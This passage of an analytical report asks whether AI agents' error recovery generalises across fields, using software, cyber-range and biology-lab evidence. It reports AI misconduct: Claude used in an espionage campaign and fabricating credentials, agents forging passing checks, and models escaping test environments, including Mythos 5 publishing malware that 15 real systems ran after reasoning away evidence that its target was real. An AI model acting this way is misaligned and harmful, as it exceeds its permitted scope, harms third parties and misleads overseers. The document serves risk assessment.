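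A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight.

These figures show progress on long tasks but do not measure recovery separately. Agents may have needed less help because they made fewer mistakes, and a person may step in for reasons other than an error, such as a change of plan. OpenAI warned that researchers could also have given agents a different mix of work as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

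The rates also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training, 35% when launching it, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Even an agent that reports success may need help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

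## Whether recovery carries over from one kind of work to another

Recovery can be a shared bottleneck only if it is one skill that works in many fields, and it might be. An agent that habitually checks its results, doubts its assumptions and tries other approaches could do so as readily in a spreadsheet as in a software repository. But people who are good at fixing errors often rely on knowing how things go wrong in their own field. A bookkeeper whose totals differ by a multiple of nine suspects that somebody swapped two digits. A programmer whose test passes alone but fails alongside others suspects that an earlier test changed something and didn't restore it. If agents depend mainly on this kind of knowledge, they will have to acquire it field by field.

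Both accounts could be partly true, since checking a result may be a general habit while finding the cause of an error takes specialist knowledge. Any test also has to separate an agent's skill from the help its environment gives.

### Recovery in three fields

In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, agents working on software missed most of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake. Agents doing terminal work, which the paper calls computer use, noticed most of their first mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Agents analyzing biological data tended to miss their mistakes and then fail the task. Only 4% of their successful runs contained an identifiable mistake, compared with 44% in software and 23% in terminal work.

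Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback from tests, which show software agents their mistakes and confirm repairs. Error messages may be why agents noticed so many of their mistakes in the terminal, but terminal work often has no equivalent of a test suite to check that the whole job is now right. In data analysis, a badly chosen statistical method may produce a plausible number and no error message.

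However, difficulty explains part of the gap. The paper's figures imply that in runs with no identifiable mistake, agents solved roughly 77% of the software tasks and about 51% of the terminal tasks. In runs with at least one mistake, the success rate was therefore about 5 percentage points lower for software and about 32 points lower for terminal work. Better feedback could account for the smaller drop in software, but so could less serious mistakes.

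The same five models produced the software and terminal runs, but the biology runs came from eight models, most of them newer, in different scaffolds. The newer models did not recover well in biology, which is weak evidence, given only 102 biology runs, against the idea that general progress improves recovery in every kind of work. A controlled experiment would give the same agents the same tasks, with tests and error messages available in only some of the runs.

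Combining results from different fields would be misleading. Across all the runs, agents that noticed their first mistake succeeded less often than agents that didn't, but only because most of the agents that noticed were doing terminal work, where agents rarely recovered.

### Recovering twice in the same run

Duan and colleagues paired each error that an agent had repaired with every later error in the same run, which keeps the model, task and environment the same. Typing into the wrong field twice makes a same-type pair, while typing into the wrong field and later entering a wrong file path makes a different-type pair. The last column covers only pairs in which the agent repaired both errors and the timing was clear.

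| Later error | Pairs | Later error repaired | Second repair as fast or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | 200 | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| All pairs | 613 | 56.8% | 63.5% |

Agents repaired 51.7% of all the errors in the dataset. Duan and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse what it learned from one recovery when a similar error comes up, but they say the evidence that this carries over to different types of error is limited.

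Even the same-type result could arise without any learning. Suppose an agent always repairs misplaced clicks and never repairs wrong file paths. Its first recovery must be from a misplaced click, so it will repair the next error if that is also a misplaced click and fail if it is a wrong file path. The table would show 100% recovery for the same error type and 0% for a different type, although the agent learned nothing from its first recovery. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that error types may differ in difficulty.

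The different-type figure is better evidence about a general habit. If some runs involved more careful checking than others, a successful recovery would predict recovery from the next error of any type, and the rate should be above average. It is slightly below average. Repair speed shows no benefit either. Ties count as "as fast", so somewhat more than half of the second repairs would fall in that column even with no learning.

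But the overall average may be the wrong comparison. A run with two errors can supply only one pair, while a run with five can supply ten, so runs that were going badly supply a disproportionate share of the pairs. The agent also has less time to repair later errors. A fairer comparison would be with later errors that followed an unrepaired error, but the paper does not report this. Both errors in a pair also come from the same task, so the data cannot show whether recovery carries over to another field.

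A comparison between agents also gives some reason to doubt that recovery is one ability. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks on which all three desktop agents made errors and at least one agent repaired all of its own. All three repaired all of their errors on 7.8% of these tasks, and only one did on 52.9%. If recovery were a single ability, the best agent would mostly succeed wherever the others did, and on other tasks too. But chance could also produce much of this variation, since each agent attempted each task only once.

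*AndroidFlux* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, tests how well agents repair their own errors and those of other agents. One agent's recovery rate ranged from 10% to 82%, depending on whose errors it inherited. Redoing a step is often enough to fix a slip in carrying out a sound plan, but when the plan itself is wrong, the agent first has to recognise that. Agents were seldom the best at repairing their own errors. However, one group of systems, agentic frameworks, did best with errors from every source, as would be expected if the ability to recover were partly general.

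### Recovery in an unfamiliar game

A new game is a fairly good test of whether recovering from errors is a general habit, because agents cannot have learned in advance how things go wrong in it. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, into a survival game for seven hours, all with the same scaffold. The agents had to find food, fight, build shelters and craft equipment without ready-made strategies or web search. The game rejected invalid actions, such as building on unsuitable ground or crafting without enough material.

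Agents recovered from explicit errors in all four kinds of activity. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and ate, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site. Of the agents that lacked materials or lost a fight, all but one later crafted something or won another fight.

The scoring counts any eventual success as a recovery, no matter how many attempts it took. MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections for invalid building sites before it succeeded. Stronger agents revised their programs soon after a rejection, while weaker ones often kept trying until something worked. Only the quicker kind of recovery would be much use where each attempt was expensive.

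The agents did worse when they got no signal that something was missing. Twelve of the 14 filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and several entered dangerous areas without full armour. Ten completed every stage of farming, but none of them cooked more than one basic kind of meal.

In the clearest example, five agents built all 37 pieces of a shelter, which took hundreds of actions, but only three fitted a lock to its door. The lock needed two units of wood and one of stone, and its instructions were on the same page as the shelter's. The other two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, moved on to other things once the counter of shelter pieces reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter helped agents stay focused on the shelter, but that agents could overlook a last step without its own counter.

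The results suggest that responding to explicit errors is a general habit, at least within one game. They are weaker evidence about unprompted checking, because an agent without full armour may have planned badly or preferred to spend its time on something else. There was only one seven-hour run, so some of the differences between agents could be luck.

### Training in one field and testing in another

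If recovery is a general skill, practising it in one field should improve it elsewhere. Scout, the small verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on software and terminal runs, provides some evidence of this. They had it choose among 16 attempts at each task in BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis that was not part of its training. Success rose from 50.1% for a single attempt to 53.2%. This gain of 3.1 points was larger than the 2.4 points Scout added on software tasks, but much smaller than the 8.4 points it added on terminal tasks.

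So some of what Scout learned about spotting bad runs applied outside the fields it had trained on. But agents analyse biological data largely by writing code, so the new field was not very different from those fields. Scout also only chose among finished attempts and did not repair any, so this is evidence about detection, not diagnosis or recovery.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recover from its own failures at terminal tasks. They saved the state of the machine after each failure and had a stronger model continue from there. The small model then learned to imitate the stronger model's successful repairs. In a second stage, the small model made several attempts to recover from the same failed state, and reinforcement learning favoured the attempts that completed the task.

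The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. It also gained 20 points on the AIME 2025 maths competition and 11 on a set of spreadsheet tasks. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so practice at recovering may not be the cause. Imitating a stronger model could improve reasoning in general, and ordinary training on terminal tasks might also have helped. In a more specific comparison, limited to terminal work, the model recovered more often from each of five kinds of error than one trained with standard reinforcement learning. But the model was told in a prompt that it was recovering from a failed attempt, so the training gave it more practice in diagnosing and repairing errors than in noticing them.

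*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) tested whether agents notice errors without such a warning. An agent took over a desktop task up to 25 steps after the mistake that had ruined an earlier run, with the earlier steps presented as its own. None of the six agents tested noticed more than 44% of the errors at any takeover point. From a clean start, Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors from its own failed runs. An agent can therefore be good at a kind of work and still be poor at noticing its own mistakes.

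Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B hints about its errors, kept the runs in which it recovered, and trained it on those runs with the hints removed. The share of errors it noticed in tasks held out from training rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. On Odysseys, a separate benchmark that starts from a clean state, the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. The gain on Odysseys is a useful sign of transfer, but because the tasks start clean, it is hard to tell whether the model recovered from more errors or made fewer.

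The benefits can also be uneven. Li and Cai's recovery training improved on the untrained model for all five types of error they identified, including mismatched data and misread search results. The table shows their models' scores before and after training on simulated customer-service tasks in three industries.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0 → 38.0 | 45.2 → 44.7 | 14.4 → 26.3 |
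| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 → 46.0 | 43.0 → 46.5 | 24.8 → 24.6 |

The smaller model improved only in telecom, and the larger one only in the other two domains. A general habit of recovery should have helped more evenly. However, these are overall task scores, and some of the variation may be noise, so they don't show that recovery itself failed to transfer.

*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports that recovery training for models that control robots carried over from one simulator to others and to real-world tasks. The training covered only picking things up and putting them down, mainly with a small model. The result shows that recovery can carry over to new surroundings when the task stays much the same.

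Together, these experiments suggest that recovery is more likely to be a partly general skill than a purely field-specific one. But most of the transfer is between similar kinds of work, such as coding and data analysis. To unlock many dangerous tasks at once, recovery would have to carry over between kinds of work that are much less alike.

### Feedback that makes recovery possible

How far recovery carries over also depends on the feedback in the new field. In these studies, agents generally did best where feedback was fast, clear, accurate and easy to get.

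When feedback is fast, the agent can still connect it with its cause. In the failures that Hu and colleagues annotated, 78% of errors became visible at least three steps after the mistake, and the median delay was 17 steps. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so a mistake was sometimes out of view before its effects appeared.

Clear feedback helps the agent find the cause. A message that an item needs more wood nearly gives the fix, while an empty departure field on an airline's website could have several causes. Feedback is easy to get if the agent loses little by trying again, as MiMo-V2.6-Pro did several hundred times.

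Feedback is truthful if it indicates success only when the step has succeeded. The agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line got a quick, clear, but misleading message. Agents can also corrupt feedback. Rahman and colleagues found some that forged a passing check or wrote a placeholder instead of a real solution, most often in open-ended, science-like tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

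In the model of runs that go off track and return, fast and clear feedback raises $r$, the chance of getting back on track at each step. The chance of irreversible failure, $b$, stays low when attempts use few resources and can be undone. False feedback lowers the catch rate because it hides errors, so the agent has no reason to look for them.

None of these studies varied the four features separately, so their relative importance is unknown. The features still give a reason to expect uneven progress, even if recovery is a general skill. A computer network can respond to an intruder's command within seconds, while a failed cell culture may take days to show that anything is wrong. The same improvement in recovery could therefore matter much sooner in cyberattacks than in biology.

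## The test in cyberattacks

If better error recovery unlocks any dangerous tasks, cyberattacks are the most likely to be among them, because feedback is usually fast and clear and the attacker loses little when an attempt fails.

In late 2025, Irregular named long-range planning, keeping track of state and recovering from errors as the three gaps. Models were already good at single tasks by then. Top scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's own hard puzzles, which it keeps private so that models cannot train on them, success rates rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. In realistic networks, the same models often wrote correct commands but could not work out what to try next when an approach failed.

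This only partly supports the claim. Irregular did not rank the three gaps, and it also blamed remaining weaknesses in single-task skill. The gaps are hard to tell apart, because an agent that forgets which machines it has tried and tries them again looks just like one that cannot give up a bad idea. Irregular also saw models beginning to recover from simple dead ends, so this part of the barrier was already weakening.

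### When people catch the errors

In an espionage campaign from the same period, people did some of the checking that agents did badly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. In September 2025, the group was using Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

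Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign by Anthropic's estimate. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A made-up login produces no error message until someone tries it, so fast feedback only helps an agent that seeks it.

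The attackers' own software also tracked the state of each attack and managed the move from one phase to the next. People and this software together covered part of each of Irregular's three gaps, so the 80–90% figure is a poor guide to how far Claude would have got alone. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the agent's report at the end of each is false one time in five. If nobody checks, all five reports are true in only 33% of attempts. A person who spots each false report and sends the agent back could rescue most of the other attempts with a few minutes' work.

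### From step 16 to the end of the range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how far agents get without human help. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks without real victims. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the chain.

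In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had got stuck.

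With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would show a difference as large as 3 against 6 by chance more than a third of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between Opus 4.6, which never finished, and the two versions together, which finished 9 times in 20. AISI also notes that an improved version of an existing model can bring a notable jump without the launch of a new model.

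The April averages suggest that runs ended at a few hard steps rather than through small mistakes adding up, although seven unfinished runs are too few to be confident. The first version completed roughly 220 steps, 96 of them in the three finished runs, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same risk of ending the run, a 30% chance of finishing would go with unfinished runs that stopped after about 12 steps on average. The model seems to have got through the early steps fairly dependably and then met something it could not pass.

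Irregular has also changed its assessment. Its *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a way to score the difficulty of whole attacks, states that models can now chain single tasks into full operations.

### What longer runs and more attempts add

A model with a larger budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) has more chances to retry, so some of the progress might come from longer runs rather than better models. AISI's range attempts could use up to 100 million tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how scores rise with the token budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using seven benchmarks that included the 32-step range and a set of 71 shorter cyber puzzles. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the software replaced earlier turns with a summary so the model could continue.

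Of the five models they analysed on the range, three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one. "Still improving" is a weak condition, however. With $y(B)$ as the average share of the range completed within a budget $B$, the researchers calculated

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

and counted a model as still improving if $g$ was at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in budget. On a 32-step range, a model meets this condition if the last 50 million tokens bring it about a tenth of a step. The result therefore doesn't show that much larger budgets would carry the three models to the end.

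Sonnet 4.5 had the same token budget as the stronger models and could have used it to keep trying, but beyond some point the extra tokens hardly helped. So extra attempts within a run cannot by themselves explain the difference between models. They help a model that can do something new with them, as GPT-5.5 did in AISI's time-horizon tests on single tasks. With the tests' limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. It evidently had the knowledge that the sixth task required but needed more tokens to complete it.

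McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the long run succeeded 65.7% of the time on average, while at least one of the ten short runs succeeded 72.0% of the time. The advantage of splitting the budget shrank with newer models, and for Opus 4.6 the single long run did better. Newer models apparently benefit from the history of a long run, which could be because they learn from failed attempts or simply because they keep useful work. The comparison left out both sets of cyber tests.

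Cheap restarts also make recovery less necessary. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of finishing at least one of five independent runs, even if it gets no better at repairing errors within a run. According to AISI's figures from July 2026, a 100-million-token run on the range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker could discard failed runs on a range, but on a live network somebody might notice the first failure.

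The test software also gave the models some help with detecting errors, because it told them whether they had completed the task, though not whether they were making progress. An agent that announced success too early, much as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, would therefore have found out and could have continued. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields, resubmitting answers raised scores by 9 percentage points without such feedback and by 25 with it. On Terminal-Bench the gains were 8 and 12 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. McFadyen and colleagues could not make this comparison for cyber tasks because AISI had run those only with feedback. Feedback may have made little difference on the range, since an agent can often test for itself whether it controls a machine.

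### Recovery, knowledge or planning

Agents were also getting better at single tasks as they got further along the range, so it is hard to say how much error recovery contributed. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

McFadyen and colleagues found that, on the 71 cyber puzzles, newer models solved tasks that older models could not, solved tasks more consistently, and used less text to do so. The first gain was largest on the harder tasks, which suggests new knowledge or skill, although better recovery from errors might also let an agent reach a solution that an older one never reached. Greater consistency, like a longer time horizon, could come from fewer errors or from better recovery. The researchers left the 32-step range out of this analysis because it is a single task.

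Comparing models that are similarly good at single tasks is more revealing. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made this comparison for two models that anyone can download.

| Model | On 70 single tasks | On the 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 | As far as Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Not as far as Sonnet 4.5 |

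Both models got less far on the range than their single-task skill would suggest. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Something that short puzzles do not measure seems to matter in long attacks, and recovery is plausibly part of it, along with planning and memory. The models might also have stalled because they lacked knowledge that the 70 tasks do not test. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also notes that its progress curves cannot show whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

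Several groups have read through runs by agents that perform penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examines 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems, and attributes 42% to capability gaps, such as missing tools or knowledge. In the rest, the agent had the abilities it needed but searched badly or lost track of its situation. Some agents committed to one path too early and missed easier ones, and others completed separate stages without connecting them.

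These categories don't separate failures of recovery from other failures. An agent that has the right idea but writes a malformed command is counted as having a capability gap, though it could have recovered by reading the error message and correcting the command. Committing to a bad path starts as a planning mistake and becomes a failure of recovery only if the agent stays on the path despite evidence that it is wrong. The 42% therefore doesn't measure how many failures would remain if agents were better at recovery.

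*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) looks more closely at stalled runs by an older agent. The stalls included about ten rounds of a single failing approach and long stretches of repeated analysis. The paper attributes them to how the agent chose a hypothesis and committed to it, although the repeated analysis looks like a memory problem. Of these studies, this one best supports the claim, because the agent had the evidence and still kept its wrong idea. But there were only a few such runs, and the newer version of the agent did not stall in the main comparison.

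Better agents may fail for other reasons. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) compares an existing system, VulnBot, with Intentest, which is designed to keep a more structured record of an attack. VulnBot declared success too early, missed signals in long outputs and repeated stages it had already completed. Its failed runs used about 33 of the 40 rounds allowed, so it rarely failed for lack of time. Intentest failed on only a few tasks, mostly expert-level ones that required detailed knowledge of how particular software works internally. The paper promotes Intentest, so its account of why Intentest fails deserves some caution, but it is plausible that fixing one weakness exposes the next.

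*Reveree* (2026) finds a knowledge-like barrier in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. On one set of puzzles, failed runs kept up with successful ones in the early stages but fell behind when the agent had to identify the program's algorithm. About 76% of successful runs reached that stage, compared with 46% of failed ones. *Reveree* concludes that the agents understood the program's general structure but not the details they needed.

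In the same study, most of the Claude models' failed runs ended because the budget ran out, including 95% of those by a Sonnet model. This doesn't explain why the runs were going badly. When the researchers raised the limits, the runs that still failed either used up the larger allowance or hit another limit.

These studies suggest that weaker agents often fail because they mishandle information they have already seen, while stronger agents more often fail where the task requires specialist understanding. If the same is true of the leading models, poor error recovery was one bottleneck in cyberattacks, and limited specialist understanding remains another. However, none of these studies covers the runs on AISI's range, so they cannot show how much of the progress from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview came from better recovery.

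### What a range leaves out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. The agent also starts with access to the network, so the tests don't cover breaking in. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that the results don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

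*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of defenders on several other ranges. Without defenders, attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time, depending on the range, and Opus 4.6 did far better than the other models. When AI agents defended the network, the attackers' success rate fell to 0–55%. In the model of runs that go off track and return, a defender who can shut the attacker out raises $b$, the chance of irreversible failure, and so lowers the agent's catch rate.

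Ranges also make recovery easier because their designers build in a chain of weaknesses, so an agent that hits a dead end can be sure that another path exists. A real system may have no such path, and the right response to repeated failure might be to give up. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes tests on real software, points out that tests with known solutions are limited by the attack paths that somebody planted or documented. A test with no guaranteed solution would also show whether an agent can recognise a hopeless task.

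### An error that survived good recovery

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during puzzles that were supposed to be simulated.

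In one of them, the model Mythos 5 had to attack a made-up company. The prompt told it that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Early in the run, the model correctly reasoned that publishing a piece of malware would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. It published the malware, and 15 real systems ran it. When automated security scanners installed it, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

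By most measures of recovery, the model did well in this run. It took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them to get the software published. When one route failed, it backtracked and tried another until one worked. Yet it never corrected the false belief on which the effort rested. Even in one of the strongest models of 2026, then, the ability to get past obstacles did not ensure that the model would give up a wrong belief.

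After examining the incident more closely, Anthropic concluded that its original claim that Claude believed the targets were simulated was too strong, because it rested on what the model had written. The researchers showed each output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the run itself, the model clearly treated the evidence as real about 1% of the time, called it part of the simulation 72% of the time, and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

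Here the agent explained the evidence away, and the gap resembles the blind spot Tsui found when models read mistakes in their own replies. The comparison makes the blind spot look somewhat larger than it was, because the copies were asked a direct question and had not read the prompt's false statement about internet access. Still, the model could recognise most of the evidence but did not use it.

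The model might have gone ahead even if it had noticed that the system was real. Anthropic's researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the system was real, and had the model continue from there many times. With those signs, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Adding an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet did stop the model from using that route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

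The model's own recent activity also seems to have made it more likely to keep going. The researchers inserted a reminder about which systems were within the task's scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

Anthropic describes the problem as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, so the model's inclinations may matter more here than its ability to detect errors. The other incidents also suggest this. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when the researchers reran it from points in the same record. Anthropic's assessment leaves out a separate incident that AISI reported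 from its own testing of Mythos 5.

This case fits poorly with the argument about dangerous tasks, which treats an agent's uncaught errors as a barrier that protects people. Here the uncaught error caused the harm, and an agent that was better at correcting its beliefs would have left the 15 systems alone. The run timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing a second piece of harmful software, so its persistence did not complete the puzzle either.

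Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But those two models took such an action only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

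## The test in biological laboratory work

On a cyber range, the agent runs its own commands and often sees the result within seconds. In a biology laboratory, a person usually does the work and asks an AI model for advice when an experiment fails. The model may diagnose the problem, but the person has to notice the failure, describe it and make the fix. Advising on recovery is therefore a different ability from performing it, and most of the evidence from biology is about advice.

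AI advice still matters to the argument about dangerous tasks, because it could help a novice finish work that would otherwise stall. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it.

### Why laboratory feedback is hard to use

Laboratory feedback is slow, expensive and often ambiguous. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a three-day experiment to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work. The first two days ended with an overnight wait, so participants learned only the next day whether a step had worked. A coding agent could run its tests hundreds of times overnight.

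A novice may also struggle to tell why an experiment failed. If a batch of cells dies, the cause may be contamination, the wrong material, too long a wait or rough handling. The dead cells can look much the same in each case, but each cause calls for a different remedy.

Suppose a failure has eight equally likely causes, and each takes three days to test. Someone who tests them one at a time will need between four and five tests on average, or about two weeks. Testing all eight at once is faster but uses more material. And if the mistake has ruined a sample that took weeks to prepare, the person also has to prepare another.

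An adviser who identifies the right cause on the first try would save most of that time. Good diagnosis should therefore matter more in a laboratory than in a code repository, where an agent can try eight fixes in a few minutes. By this reasoning, AI models that diagnose failed experiments well should help novices a great deal.

### How good the advice is on paper

AISI tested this kind of diagnosis for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which covers models released up to that October. AISI wrote open-ended questions about common problems in experiments. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, which would be roughly 83% on the biology questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested could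 do so.

Language models graded the answers, and AISI says the work of checking such graders' quality is unfinished. If the graders favour long and fluent answers, the tested models' lead is smaller than it looks. A separate set of questions included photographs like those a novice might take when asking for help. Models did much worse than experts on these questions until mid-2025, when some first outperformed the experts.

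AISI also had people without relevant expertise write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for a virology procedure. Those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. It had some protocols tested in a laboratory to validate the scores.

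Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times the chance. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, or 2.7 times as many. If 50% of the internet group had, it would mean 82% of the AI group did. AISI does not give the two success rates, so we can't tell how much the chance of success rose. The comparison also scored only a written document, and carrying out a protocol takes more than writing feasible instructions.

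The best-known public test of troubleshooting in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed with the Center for AI Safety. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a test of practical help with virology laboratory experiments. Of its 279 questions, 172 require images (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

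In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 60 of the questions to novices, who worked with AI on some and with only the internet on others. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the answer has to pick out every true one. The novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. A random guess is right one time in 16 on a four-statement question and one time in 1,024 on a ten-statement question, so novices without AI may have done little better than chance.

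The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. Only ten novices took this and the other question-and-answer tests, although each answered many questions.

A written test also gives the test-taker information that a novice in a real laboratory would have to notice and put into words. ProtocolQA, another common benchmark, plants an error in each of a set of published protocols and describes what might go wrong as a result. The model then chooses which step to change from a list of options. Because the question already describes the failure and the relevant facts, a high score is evidence of good diagnosis but not of detection.

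### What novices achieved in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the advice helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

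The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task, a stocked laboratory and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, but no instruction in how to do the tasks. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

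The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, the middle three in the table. The rates for single tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research group that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
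| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the completion rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. If the three core tasks were independent, a 1.4-fold increase on each would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7, but the trial's direct count shows no sign of such an increase.

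Other results also point to a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group completed that task compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, but they suggest that the AI group got further before it stopped.

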